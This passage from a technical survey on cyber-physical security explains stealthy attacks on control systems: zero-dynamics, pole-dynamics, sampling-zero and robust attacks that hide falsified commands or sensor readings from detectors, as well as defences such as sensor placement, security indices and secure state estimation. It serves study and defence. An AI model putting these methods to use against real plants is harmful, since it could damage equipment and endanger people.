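Whether the hidden motion does harm depends mainly on the size of $\nu$. If a hidden deviation of 0.01 grows by 10% at each step, so that $\nu = 1.1$, it passes 1 after 49 steps and 100 after 97. If it shrinks by 10% at each step instead, it is below 0.0001 after 44 steps. An invariant zero is *stable* if $|\nu| < 1$ and unstable if $|\nu| > 1$. In continuous time, a zero is stable if its real part is negative and unstable if its real part is positive. Control engineers often call a plant with an unstable zero *non-minimum phase*.

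Teixeira and colleagues connect this to damage by defining a safe set, a bounded range of states in which nothing breaks. An unstable hidden motion carries the plant along a straight line away from its normal state, so the plant eventually leaves the safe set, provided the linear model still holds that far out. With a stable zero, the deviation is largest at the start, so an attacker could make the hidden tank in the two-tank plant overflow only if it were already overflowing.

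The zero depends on the sensors and actuators as well as the physics, so a different sensor can make a dangerous hidden motion harmless or remove it. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (Eslami, Yu and Pirani, 2026) compares several sensor choices for the sideways motion of a car. The model has two state variables, the sideways velocity and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. The attacker controls a turning force on the car.

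If the car measures only its yaw rate, there is one invariant zero and it is stable. The hidden motion is a sideways slide without any turning, and the tyres bring it to a stop. If the car measures only its sideways acceleration, the zero's stability depends on the stiffness of each axle's tyres multiplied by the axle's distance from the centre of gravity. The zero is stable when this product is larger for the rear axle and unstable when it is larger for the front. Worn rear tyres could therefore turn a harmless hidden motion into a growing one, even while the car remains stable to drive. If the car measures both quantities, as a common inertial sensor does, there is no invariant zero and no hidden motion, because two independent readings determine a state of two numbers.

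### When the plant starts in the wrong place

A zero-dynamics attack needs a matching starting state, and a plant in normal operation doesn't have one. In the two-tank example, the hidden tank would have to be 100 millimetres above its normal level when the attacker first slows the pump. If it starts at its normal level, no extra water comes through the pipe to make up for the slower pump. The gauge reading falls by 10 millimetres after one step and by 18 after two. Without a controller to correct it, the reading settles 50 millimetres below normal.

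These readings are identical to those of a healthy plant whose hidden tank started 100 millimetres too low. The attack therefore remains undetectable under the definition, but only to a monitor with no information about the hidden tank's starting level. A Kalman filter that has been running for an hour has a good estimate of that level. It predicts a steady gauge reading, so the falling reading produces a large residual.

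Teixeira and colleagues note in their account of the attack that it is perfectly stealthy only if the plant starts on the hidden trajectory, and that a large mismatch may reveal it. They examined the problem more closely in *Revealing stealthy attacks in control systems* (2012). *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016) cites that kind of mismatch as a reason why attacks that are undetectable in theory may be detectable in practice.

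How much this protects the plant again depends on whether the zero is stable. Shim and colleagues show that the mismatch affects the readings in the same way as a single jolt to the plant when the attack begins. If the controller keeps the plant stable, the response to the jolt dies away exponentially. Its size is proportional to the initial attack signal, so an attacker can make it as small as they like by starting small. In the two-tank plant, a start that corresponds to 1 millimetre in the hidden tank moves the gauge by only 0.1 millimetre in the first step, far less than the 2-millimetre scatter in the single tank's residual during normal operation.

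The starting transient is a real obstacle only to attacks that are fairly harmless anyway. With an unstable zero, the attacker can start with a smaller deviation, and this only delays the damage. At 10% growth per step, starting ten times smaller delays it by about 24 steps. With a stable zero, the hidden deviation never grows beyond its starting size, so an attack that begins too small to notice can't do much harm later.

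### Monitors with information about the starting state

Operators often know something about a system's starting state without relying on its sensors. For example, a vehicle that has just been switched on has zero velocity, whatever its instruments show. In *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, Chen, Kar and Moura (2015) worked out how much this knowledge helps detect attacks. They give the monitor the value of $\Omega x(0)$, where $x(0)$ is the starting state and the matrix $\Omega$ picks out the quantities or combinations of quantities the operator knows. They assume that the attacker cannot falsify this information.

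Let $\theta$ be the difference between the true starting state and the false one that an undetectable attack relies on. Chen and colleagues prove that the attack is undetectable exactly when, for some $\theta$, an input exists that holds the output at zero from $\theta$, and $\Omega\theta$ is zero, so that the known facts fit the false state as well as the true one. Each additional fact can only reduce the set of undetectable attacks. In the two-tank plant, $\theta$ lies entirely in the hidden tank, so a single trustworthy dipstick reading of that tank at the start would expose every attack through the pump.

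Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated remotely piloted aircraft with four state variables: horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, pitch angle and pitch rate. Sensors measured all of them except the pitch rate. The attacker, who could alter both actuators and both velocity readings, carried out a zero-dynamics attack lasting 31 time steps. A detector without any information about the starting state never raised an alarm, but an otherwise identical detector given the initial horizontal velocity raised one at step 3.

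The simulation contained no noise, so the detector could treat any contradiction as proof of an attack. A real detector has to tolerate small contradictions, so an attacker could again avoid detection by starting small. The hidden motion in this test faded slowly, though, so an attack that started small would not have grown.

### Attacks that need no false starting state

An attack whose effect on the output is exactly zero from the first step stays hidden even from a defender who knows the complete starting state. Chen and colleagues call such attacks *zero-state inducing*, because they change the output by what a plant starting at zero would produce with no input, which is zero. An attacker can sustain one indefinitely if and only if a single step of the attack can push the plant, without changing that step's readings, into a nonzero state from which some further input holds the output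 at zero. The two-tank plant is immune because any change to the pump reaches the gauge one step later, and the attacker has no other input with which to cancel it.

This immunity depends on the layout. Suppose two identical upper tanks, each with its own pump, drain into a lower tank with a gauge. An attacker who controls both pumps can fill one upper tank while letting the other run down at the same rate. In the linear model, the total flow into the lower tank stays the same, so the gauge stays steady while one upper tank eventually overflows and the other runs dry. The attack works whatever the starting levels were, and whether or not the operator knew them.

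*Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of attack *perfectly undetectable*. The condition for an actuator to take part is that the other compromised components can cancel its entire effect on the measurements, and they can then cancel a signal of any size. *A Graph Theoretic Characterization of Perfect Attackability and Detection* (2015) states that a system allows such an attack if and only if it is not *left invertible*. A system is left invertible if, starting from a state of zero, only a zero input gives a zero output.

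These attacks are worse than those that use an ordinary invariant zero, which is an isolated value of $\nu$ and limits the attacker to the growth rate set by the plant. If the system is not left invertible, the system matrix lacks full column rank at every $\nu$. The attacker can then choose the growth rate, and a designer can no longer rely on the zeros being stable.

Milošević and colleagues use the condition to rank actuators by how exposed they are. An actuator's *security index* is the smallest number of sensors and actuators, itself included, that an attacker must control to use it in a perfectly undetectable attack. If the operator has protected the lower gauge in the three-tank example, each pump has an index of two, because the attacker needs the other pump to hide the first one's effect on that gauge. Adding an unprotected gauge to one of the upper tanks raises the index to three,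 because the attacker must also falsify that gauge. If the operator protects the new gauge too, the attack becomes impossible. Adding a sensor never lowers any actuator's index, and an unprotected sensor raises it by at most one.

Adding actuators can lower the index but never raise it. Designers who add spare actuators so that the plant can survive a breakdown therefore also give an attacker more ways to cancel a trace. The index can also change abruptly. In one example, an actuator affects a protected sensor only through a weak link of strength 0.01, and that link makes a hidden attack impossible. If the link disappears, as can happen when a power line is out of service, the attacker can stay hidden using that actuator alone.

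Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a small power grid with three generators and six buses. The attacker disturbs the electrical load at two buses, and the monitor measures one generator's rotor angle and speed. Both disturbances reach that generator only through the same point in the grid, so one can cancel the other there, whatever the properties of the lines. In the simulation, the speeds of the other two generators diverged while the measured generator's speed stayed normal.

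The researchers then replaced the speed measurement with the voltage angle at a different bus. This gave the disturbances two separate routes to the sensors and eliminated the perfectly undetectable attack. Four invariant zeros remained, so an attacker could still exploit a monitor without the starting state, but all four had negative real parts, so the hidden motions die out. The number of sensors was the same as before, and the improvement came entirely from the location of one of them.

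### An experiment with four tanks

Teixeira and colleagues carried out a zero-dynamics attack on a physical laboratory rig with two lower tanks, two upper tanks and two pumps. Tank 3 sits above tank 1 and drains into it, and tank 4 sits above tank 2 and drains into it. Pump 1 feeds tanks 1 and 4, and pump 2 feeds tanks 2 and 3, so each pump supplies one lower tank and the upper tank on the opposite side. The controller is meant to hold the lower levels steady, and a deviation in the upper tanks can go undetected.

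The crossed pipes can make such a deviation grow. Suppose each pump sends 30% of its water to its lower tank and 70% to its upper one, and that tank 3 drains 1 litre a minute too much into tank 1. To keep tank 1 steady, pump 1 has to send it 1 litre a minute less, which also cuts the flow into tank 4 by 2.3 litres a minute. Once tank 4 has fallen far enough to drain 2.3 litres a minute less into tank 2, pump 2 has to make up the difference, which sends another 5.4 litres a minute into tank 3, where there was already too much. With the shares reversed, the same sequence adds less than 0.2 litres a minute to tank 3, and the deviation fades. According to the rig's equations, the plant has an unstable zero only when the shares that the two pumps send to their lower tanks add up to less than 100%.

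For the zero-dynamics run, the researchers put the rig in its unstable configuration. A remote computer controlled the tanks over a wireless network. It also ran an anomaly detector, based on a Kalman filter, that would raise an alarm if the size of the residual reached 0.4. The plant counted as safe if no tank was empty or overflowing. The simulated attacker could alter only the commands to the two pumps.

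The attack began about 30 seconds into the run. The residual rose slightly but stayed below the threshold. At about 55 seconds tank 3 was empty, and the detector had not raised an alarm. Shortly afterwards one of the pumps reached its limit, and the plant no longer behaved as the linear model predicted. The attack signal then no longer matched the hidden motion, and the residual shot past the threshold, so the detector caught the attack only after it had succeeded.

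This was a single run, and Teixeira and colleagues chose the detector's threshold partly for illustration instead of tuning it to a stated false-alarm rate. A tighter threshold might have caught the slight early rise, but it would also have caused more false alarms. The run shows that the attack can work outside the theory's ideal conditions. The plant was nonlinear, its sensors were noisy and it did not start on the hidden trajectory, yet these imperfections produced only a small residual in the 25 seconds the attacker needed. A physical limit of the equipment finally exposed the attack. Teixeira and colleagues therefore consider plants with oversized actuators especially vulnerable, because a more powerful pump lets the hidden motion continue longer before it reaches such a limit.

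## When hidden motion is harmful and feasible

The researchers who attacked the four-tank rig could give it an unstable zero by choosing how much water each pump sent to each tank. The owner of an ordinary plant has to find out whether it has one, and can't tell from the physics alone, because a digital controller can add zeros that the physical plant lacks.

### Zeros that come from sampling

A digital controller typically reads the sensors at fixed intervals, holds each command constant until the next reading, and receives no data in between. The hidden motions that matter are therefore those of the sampled plant, which describes how the state changes from one reading to the next. Shim and colleagues show that these motions can be unstable even if the plant's own hidden motions all die out.

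Whether this happens depends largely on the plant's *relative degree*, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. In the normal form it is $r$, the number of visible state variables. A gauged tank fed by a pump has relative degree one, because the pump acts directly on the rate at which the level changes. A cart pushed by a force has relative degree two if the sensor measures its position, because the force acts on the acceleration.

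Sampling reduces the relative degree from $r$ to one for almost every sampling interval, because even a command that acts indirectly on the output will have moved it at least slightly by the next reading. A plant with $n$ state variables has $n - r$ zeros in continuous time, one for each hidden variable. After sampling it has $n - 1$, so it gains $r - 1$ new ones, called *sampling zeros*.

As the sampling interval shrinks, the sampling zeros approach limits that depend only on the relative degree. For a relative degree of two, the limit is $-1$, on the border between stable and unstable. For three, the limits are the roots of $z^2 + 4z + 1$, about $-3.73$ (unstable) and $-0.27$ (stable). Every relative degree of three or more has at least one unstable limit, so fast sampling always gives such a plant an unstable zero. Since the limits don't depend on the plant's other parameters, keeping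 those parameters secret gives less protection against attacks that use these zeros than it does elsewhere.

Shim and colleagues use an example with two masses joined by a spring and a damper. A force acts on one mass, and a sensor measures the position of the other. The continuous-time model has relative degree three and one zero, which is stable. When the sensor is read every 0.1 seconds, the sampled model has zeros at $-3.64$, $-0.26$ and $0.90$. The zero at $0.90$ corresponds to the original one, and sampling introduces the other two.

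The zero at $-3.64$ makes the hidden deviation change sign and grow by a factor of 3.64 from one reading to the next, or about 400,000 in one second. The measured mass moves between readings but is back at its normal position each time the sensor takes one. The attack signal must also alternate in sign and grow at the same rate, so a real actuator would soon reach its limit.

Some networked controllers sample at irregular intervals, often to save network capacity. *Switched Zero Dynamics Attacks on Sampled-Data Systems with Non-Uniform Sampling* (Wolleswinkel, Mazo and Ferrari, 2025) shows that sampling zeros make these systems vulnerable too, but only if the attacker knows when the next reading will come. If the attacker predicts the time wrongly, the attack becomes visible. Longer intervals can also remove the unstable sampling zeros, but the controller then reacts later to ordinary disturbances.

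### False readings from an unstable plant

For an attacker who controls only the sensors, the plant's *poles* matter instead of its zeros. A pole gives the growth rate of a motion the plant makes without any input, and the pole is unstable if that motion grows. A pendulum balanced upright has an unstable pole because the slightest tilt increases until something corrects it.

The pendulum stays up only because the controller reacts to each small tilt. Suppose an attacker subtracts from the sensor readings a tilt that grows exactly as an uncontrolled pendulum's would. In a linear model, the controller then receives the readings of a pendulum without that tilt and keeps this imaginary pendulum upright, while nothing counteracts the real tilt. Shim and colleagues call this a *pole-dynamics attack*. As with an unstable zero, the attacker can start with a tilt too small to notice.

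*Dual Rate Control for Security in Cyber-physical Systems* (2015) shows that in a sampled plant with no pole of magnitude exactly 1, falsified sensor data can grow without limit while the signals available to the monitor stay bounded if and only if the plant has an unstable pole. This result does not cover the single water tank, whose pole is exactly 1 because $A = 1$.

The controller also matters in practice. In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) carried out a stealthy sensor attack on a laboratory setup. When the controller's own dynamics were stable, the attack worked and had nearly the worst effect that theory allows. They then tried a controller with integral action, which adds up past errors to remove any lasting offset. The attack was still possible in theory, but the integral action slowed it down, and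 the attacker could not stay hidden without perfect knowledge of the controller's internal state. Many industrial controllers use integral action, so this is a practical obstacle for attackers.

### More commands than readings

In the plant with two pumped upper tanks and one gauge below, the attacker could hide because there were more pumps than gauges. An attacker can also hide when an actuator updates faster than the sensor reports. Suppose the pump of a gauged tank accepts a new command every 30 seconds, but the gauge reports only once a minute. If the pump delivers too much in the first half of each minute and too little by the same amount in the second, every report is normal. In a single tank the surplus is gone by the end of the minute, but in a plant with unmeasured state variables, some of the deviation can carry over to the next minute and build up.

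Shim and colleagues express the condition as a count. If the plant has $p$ inputs that update every $T_a$ seconds and $q$ outputs that the sensors read every $T_s$ seconds, the danger arises when

$$q\,T_a < p\,T_s.$$

The attacker can therefore choose more values in a given time than there are readings to keep normal. The attack needs neither an unstable zero in the plant nor a false starting state.

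Their example is a model of the X-38, an experimental NASA spacecraft, with 11 state variables, 3 inputs and 9 outputs. A hidden attack was possible even though the model has three times as many outputs as inputs, because the simulated actuators updated four times for every reading. This gave the attacker 12 commands for every 9 measured values. The state drifted further and further from normal while every reading stayed exactly as it would have been without the attack.

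### An attacker without an exact model

All these attacks depend on exact cancellation, but nobody has an exact model of a real plant, not even its operator. *Stealthy Adversaries Against Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that in the classical zero-dynamics attack, any error in the attacker's value for the unstable zero makes the measured output grow exponentially. A smaller error makes the deviation smaller at first but doesn't stop its growth.

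A good model therefore delays detection without preventing it, and the delay may be long enough for the attack to do damage. The attacker of the four-tank rig had only a linear approximation, but it was accurate enough for the 25 seconds it took to empty a tank.

Park and colleagues then prove that an attacker can make up for a poor model by reading the commands and measurements throughout the attack. The attack program uses them to continually estimate how the real plant differs from the attacker's approximate model, and cancels the difference. Engineers use similar estimates to make controllers tolerate modelling errors. The controller then interacts with what looks like the approximate model. The real hidden part of the plant no longer gets any feedback, and if it has an unstable zero, it diverges on its own from almost any starting state.

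The theorem doesn't require the attacker to have an exact model, but it makes many other assumptions. The attacker has to read both data streams live, whereas the classical attacker reads nothing. They need to know the relative degree, whether a positive command initially pushes the output up or down, and a loose upper bound on how far each uncertain parameter could be from its assumed value. The plant must have an unstable zero and no zeros exactly on the stability boundary. The attack should begin when the plant is close to steady operation, because a wrong guess about the hidden state causes a visible disturbance. The attack is also only approximately hidden, and only until the damage reaches a level fixed in advance.

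Another assumption is that the defender's controller can stabilise both the real plant and the attacker's approximate model of it. Engineers design controllers to work across a range of possible plants, so a well-designed controller is more likely to satisfy this assumption.

Park and colleagues tested the result on a simulated hydroelectric generator. The turbine's time constant could lie anywhere between 4 and 6, and the attacker assumed 4. The classical attack stayed hidden when the true value was 4, but at 5 or 6 the frequency soon revealed it. The robust attack kept the frequency close to normal at all three values while the water valve's position drifted away. It also stayed hidden at 6 when the researchers added noise to the frequency measurement.

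The attack in this scenario does fairly mild damage, making the generator use too much water for the power it produces. The simulation also favored the attacker by allowing attack signals up to 20,000 times the rated unit, which no real valve drive could follow. Still, it shows that a defender cannot rely on the attacker not knowing the exact parameters. The attacker mainly needs access to live data, so Park and colleagues suggest encrypting the signals.

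In *A Stealthy Sensor Attack for Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jeon and Eun describe a similar attack on the sensors of unstable linear plants. This attack also needs only an approximate model and stays hidden until it has succeeded.

### What the actuators can deliver

An attack on an unstable zero needs an input that keeps growing, but every actuator has a limit, such as a fully open valve. In the four-tank experiment, a pump reaching its limit exposed the attack, but only after a tank had emptied. In *Zero Dynamics Attacks Subject to Actuator Saturation*, Wolleswinkel, Mazo and Ferrari (2025) worked out when the limit protects a plant before the attack does damage.

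Whether a hidden attack can cause damage depends on how three sets of states overlap: those the actuators can bring about within their limits, those that leave the readings at their normal values, and those in which nothing breaks. If every state that is both reachable and invisible is also safe, the classical attack must fail, because it either stops short of damage or shows up in the readings. An engineer can check this without listing every possible attack, by calculating an outer boundary for the reachable states. If every invisible state inside that boundary is safe, the condition holds for the plant.

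However, the condition protects only against attacks that leave no trace. Real readings contain noise, so a small trace can go unnoticed. Wolleswinkel and colleagues call an attack *relaxed* if it keeps the output within a narrow band around normal. This band allows more states than the exactly invisible set does, and some of the additional states may be both reachable and unsafe.

Their simulation of a floating wind turbine illustrates the difference. The attacker controls the angle of the blades, which can move only between $-5$ and 15 degrees, and the sensor measures the speed of the generator. With one reading a second, the plant has two unstable zeros at $1.4 \pm 0.64i$, so a hidden oscillation grows by about 54% each second. The classical attack hit the blades' angle limit, and the detector raised an alarm before the turbine left its safe range. A relaxed attack took the turbine out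 of that range before the alarm.

The relaxed attacker has to trade speed against stealth. The fastest successful attack took 5 seconds but moved the output by about 0.042, roughly four times the alarm threshold of 0.01. An attack of 11 seconds or more could keep the change in output to about 0.0045, below the threshold. The attack still succeeded when the attacker didn't know the exact starting state, but for this test the researchers raised the alarm threshold tenfold to allow for the initial disturbance.

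The attacker in these simulations knew the plant's linear equations exactly. The detector compared each reading with a fixed limit and did not add up small deviations over time, so a better detector might have caught the relaxed attack. Wolleswinkel and colleagues leave open how detectable such attacks are and whether they would work on nonlinear or uncertain plants. They do show that a plant can pass the test for the classical attack and still be vulnerable to one that leaves a small trace.

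### Steering a car

The dependence of a car's hidden motion on its sensors goes back to Shaaban, Fourati and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles*, who also put numbers on it. For a car that measures only its sideways acceleration, they found the zero at

$$s_0 = v\,\frac{C_f + C_r}{a\,C_f - b\,C_r},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $C_f$ and $C_r$ are the stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres, and $a$ and $b$ are the distances of the front and rear axles from the centre of gravity. A positive value means that the hidden motion grows.

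Shaaban and colleagues calculated the zero for a real sports utility vehicle at 5 metres per second and found $-775.3$ per second, which is very stable. But the two products in the denominator differ by less than 1%, so a small change to the car can reverse the sign. With the front axle 10 centimetres further from the centre of gravity, the zero becomes $+114.6$ per second, although the car itself is still stable.

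At that rate a hidden deviation would grow almost 100,000-fold in a tenth of a second, which no car could do. Shaaban and colleagues caution that the linear model may not hold once the motion becomes unstable. The formula gives slower growth when a car's two products differ more, and an attacker's actuators could follow slower growth more easily. The example is therefore better evidence that a modest design change can create an unstable zero than that anyone could exploit this one.

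Shaaban and colleagues also simulated a car travelling at 25 metres per second that measures only its yaw rate. A hidden sideways slide that began at 5 metres per second had almost vanished after one second. They still consider this dangerous, because even a brief slide that the car's systems do not detect could cause an accident on a highway.

Eslami and colleagues simulated the attack on a 2017 hatchback in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator. In this car the rear product is about 29% larger than the front one, so the zero is comfortably stable, and the attack faded. They also considered a car that measures only its forward acceleration, a nonlinear function of the state, and found that its hidden motion dies out as well.

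They expect actuator limits to help the defender by exposing the attack and bounding the damage. Tyres, however, often lose grip before the steering reaches its limit. The linear model then no longer describes the car, which disrupts the attacker's calculations but also makes it harder for the controller to recover and for the detector to recognise an attack.

### Nonlinear plants

Nonlinearity is a problem for an attacker because a growing hidden motion eventually leaves the region where a linear model is accurate. Park, Lee and Shim (2018), in *On Stealthiness of Zero-dynamics Attacks against Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, simulated the four-tank process with the square-root outflow law instead of a linear approximation. An attack based on the linear model became increasingly visible in the gauged lower tanks as the upper levels moved away from normal. An attack based on the nonlinear equations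 left almost no trace until an upper tank ran empty or overflowed. This held even when the attacker's figures for how the pumps divide their water were wrong by four percentage points.

The accompanying proof requires that the error in those figures be small, that the plant start near steady operation, and that the existing controller correct deviations strongly enough to outweigh the nonlinear effects. The last condition has no equivalent in the linear case.

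The known results for nonlinear plants in general are narrower. Shim and colleagues extend the robust attack to plants with one input and one output, if the input always acts with the same strength and the hidden part responds only to itself and the output. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* deals with the same kind of attack on plants with several inputs and outputs.

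*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) gives more general results for attacks on sensors. It compares two runs of the same system from different starting states. If the runs converge exponentially with the controller on and move apart without it, an attacker can do damage through false sensor readings that no detector of any design would reveal. Moving apart without the controller is the nonlinear counterpart of the unstable pole, since the plant again depends on feedback to stay where it should be.

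*Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) states that this result applies to an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. It defines a stealthy attack as one that no detector can recognise better than by random guessing. It also shows that if the whole control system, including its state estimator, is stable in the same sense, the estimates under attack converge to those the operator would have had without the attack.

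The controller affects how well such an attack is hidden. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) examines controllers that rely on perception as well as ordinary physical sensors. For nonlinear plants, the guarantee of stealth is stronger when the controller returns the system to its normal course faster, while the damage depends on how unstable the plant is without control. An engineer who tunes the controller of a nonlinear plant for quicker recovery may therefore also make false sensor readings harder to detect. If the plant and controller are both linear, the attacker can ignore how the controller works.

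## Unidentifiable attacks: knowing that something is wrong but not where

An operator who detects an attack still has to find out which components the attacker controls. Suppose a tank has two gauges, one reading 500 millimetres and the other 530. No water level produces both readings, so any monitor can detect that at least one gauge is wrong. But a level of 500 with a false second gauge fits the data exactly as well as a level of 530 with a false first gauge. Waiting doesn't help as long as the attacker keeps the two readings 30 millimetres apart.

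### Two explanations of the same readings

Pasqualetti and colleagues define this situation by comparing two attacks. Let $K$ be the set of components that the attacker really controls and $u_K$ the attack signal. The attack is *unidentifiable* if

$$y(x_K, u_K, t) = y(x_R, u_R, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

for some starting states $x_K$ and $x_R$ and some attack $u_R$ on a different set $R$ with no more components than $K$.

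Without the limit on the size of $R$, every attack would be unidentifiable, because an attacker who controlled all the sensors could have produced any readings. The limit amounts to preferring the explanation with the fewest corrupted components. If a third gauge on the tank reads 500, the readings are 500, 500 and 530. Either the gauge that reads 530 is false or the other two are, so the monitor chooses the first explanation and identifies one false gauge. If the attacker had falsified the two gauges that read 500, the monitor would be wrong, and the attack would be unidentifiable.

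An undetectable attack is always unidentifiable, because "no attack" explains the readings too. The two gauges that disagree show that the converse is false.

### The doubling rule

The number of components an attacker must compromise to avoid being located depends on the number needed to avoid being detected. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an unidentifiable attack on $k$ components exists if and only if an undetectable attack exists on at most $2k$ components.

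The factor of two comes from subtracting one explanation from the other. If attacks on $K$ and $R$ produce the same readings in a linear plant, then

$$y(x_K - x_R,\; u_K - u_R,\; t) = 0 \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The difference between the two attacks therefore does not show up in the output, so it is an undetectable attack. It uses only components in $K$ or $R$, of which there are at most $2k$.

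Conversely, an undetectable attack on $2k$ components can be split into two halves of $k$ components each. The halves cancel each other's effect on the readings, so the first half alone produces the same readings as the second half with its sign reversed, and the operator cannot tell which of the two happened.

The pipe junction with three meters illustrates the rule. The falsified readings (2, 3, 9) raise an alarm, but correcting any one meter makes them consistent, giving (2, 3, 5), (6, 3, 9) or (2, 7, 9). The first two corrections differ by (4, 0, 4), a falsification of two meters that no static monitor can detect. Because an attacker can falsify two meters without being detected, the operator cannot tell which meter is wrong when only one has been falsified.

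To locate a single false meter, the operator needs a layout in which an attacker must falsify at least three meters to stay undetected. Adding a second meter to each incoming pipe achieves this. If one incoming flow changes, the readings on both of its meters and the outgoing meter change. If the two incoming flows change by opposite amounts, the outgoing reading stays the same but the other four change.

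The rule holds for both static and dynamic monitors. On the 14-bus test grid, four false readings can evade a static monitor, and two can prevent it from locating the attack. The dynamic monitor with its trusted rotor angle detects every falsification of the other readings, so it can also locate every one.

### Recovering the state when some sensors are false

To keep a plant running, the operator mainly needs to know its true state. Estimating this state from partly falsified readings is called *secure state estimation*. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives conditions under which it is possible. In the paper's model, the attacker controls a fixed set of up to $q$ sensors and can make them send any values. The operator doesn't know which sensors are in the set.

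Fawzi and colleagues proved that the operator can recover the state from $T$ successive sets of readings if and only if, for every nonzero $z$,

$$\left|\operatorname{supp}(Cz) \cup \operatorname{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\right| > 2q.$$

Here $z$ is the difference between two possible starting states, and "supp" is the set of sensors with a nonzero entry. The left side therefore counts the sensors whose readings would ever differ between the two states. If there are only $2q$ of them, an attacker can take over $q$ and make them give the readings expected from the wrong state. Then $q$ sensors fit each state, and all the others fit both. If there are $2q + 1$ or more, the correct sensors among them always outnumber the false ones.

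*On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that this is the same problem as correcting $q$ errors in a coded message. For plants without noise, *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the equivalent condition that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any $2q$ sensors are removed. Otherwise, two different states would produce readings that differ only at the removed sensors, and the attacker could exploit that.

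In the earlier example of two joined tanks, a tenth of the difference in level flows across in each time step. Suppose the pump is off, the first tank's three gauges all read 500, and the second tank's two gauges read 600 and 700. An operator can't tell from this single set of readings which of the second tank's gauges is false, because no other gauge measures that tank's level.

One step later, the first tank's gauges read 510. A second tank at 600 would raise the first by 10 millimetres, but one at 700 would raise it by 20, so the gauge that read 700 is false. In this plant, two successive readings of any one gauge determine both levels. The operator could lose any four gauges and still know the state, and can therefore tolerate two false gauges among the five. An attacker who falsifies one gauge on each tank can make both consistent with starting levels of 500 and 700, but the other three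 are still consistent with 500 and 600, so the attacker would need a third gauge to have the majority.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) points out that no plant can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors, because removing twice that many would leave none. More data doesn't lift this limit. Fawzi and colleagues show that the number of false sensors a plant can tolerate stops growing once there are as many sets of readings as state variables. They also prove that almost all linear systems reach the maximum, which is two false sensors out of five or 17 out of 35.

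A real plant can be one of the exceptions. In the 14-bus grid, 34 of the 35 sensors measure power, which depends only on the differences between angles. The other measures a rotor angle, and without it the operator cannot determine the angles themselves. If the attacker might control that sensor too, the grid cannot tolerate even one false sensor.

Feedback can sometimes help, although it can't change a plant's zero dynamics. Fawzi and colleagues consider a local controller with trusted readings of the full state and a remote monitoring centre whose readings an attacker might falsify. If the controller can steer the plant to any state, engineers can tune it so that the monitoring centre tolerates the maximum number of false readings, while still choosing almost freely how fast the plant settles.

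However, designing a better controller does not remove the need for a recoverable state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if some controller can bring the plant to rest quickly enough no matter which $q$ sensors the attacker falsifies, then the condition for recovering the state also holds.

### The cost of searching

The natural way to recover the state is to look for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this works whenever any method does. But the search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that locating attacks is also NP-hard when they may act on the plant itself as well as the sensors.

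Checking in advance whether a plant is safe is also hard. With $n$ state variables and $p$ sensors, a direct check for unidentifiable attacks on $k$ components has to examine all $\binom{n+p}{2k}$ sets of $2k$ components. For the 14-bus grid, with 10 state variables and 35 sensors, this means 148,995 sets for $k = 2$ and about 3.2 billion for $k = 5$. The problem remains hard even when only sensors are considered. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) proves that deciding whether a plant stays observable after the removal of any $r$ sensors is coNP-complete. Finding one bad set of sensors shows that the plant fails the test, but no fast general method is known for confirming that no bad set exists. The paper also identifies special cases in which the state can be recovered in polynomial time.

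A common shortcut is to minimise the total size of the corrections to the readings instead of the number of sensors corrected. This makes the problem convex, so a computer can solve it quickly. Fawzi and colleagues tested the shortcut on the 14-bus grid, running 200 simulations for each number of false sensors and always keeping the rotor angle reading genuine. It recovered the state every time with up to four false sensors, and in more than 90% of cases with up to twelve. But the simulations picked the false sensors at random, and an attacker who chose them carefully could make recovery fail more often.

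The shortcut works less well for attacks on the plant itself. Pasqualetti and colleagues give an example with eight state variables, in which the attacker disturbs one variable that is only weakly linked to its neighbours. Disturbing three other variables, all directly measured, would produce the same readings, and each of these disturbances would be less than a third as large as the real one. Because their total is smaller, the shortcut wrongly identifies those three variables as the ones attacked. An exact search would have found the right variable, because the true explanation involves fewer components.

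Another approach uses satisfiability solvers, which are programs that search through combinations of true-or-false conditions. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) combines such a search with the geometry of the estimation problem to produce a provably correct answer.

### What the wiring alone can show

Some tests can be run knowing only which parts of the plant affect which others. Pasqualetti and colleagues draw the plant as a graph with a point for each attacked input, state variable and sensor, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. They then count how many paths can run from the attacked inputs to the sensors without sharing a point.

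If the attacked inputs outnumber the separate paths from them to the sensors, some attack stays hidden whatever the plant's numerical values are, even from an operator who knows the starting state. This happens when two pumped upper tanks drain into one gauged lower tank, because both paths run through the lower tank. If there are as many separate paths as attacked inputs, then for *almost all* numerical values no such attack exists. A computer can count the paths efficiently, without exact measurements of pipes or power lines.

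Researchers call a property *generic* if it holds for almost all values, meaning that values drawn at random would hit an exception with probability zero. The smallest change in the values can remove an exception. But engineers don't choose values at random. Suppose two pumps each split their water equally between the same two gauged tanks. The plant passes the graph test because each pump has a separate path to its own gauge. Yet an attacker can speed up one pump and slow the other by the same amount without moving either gauge.

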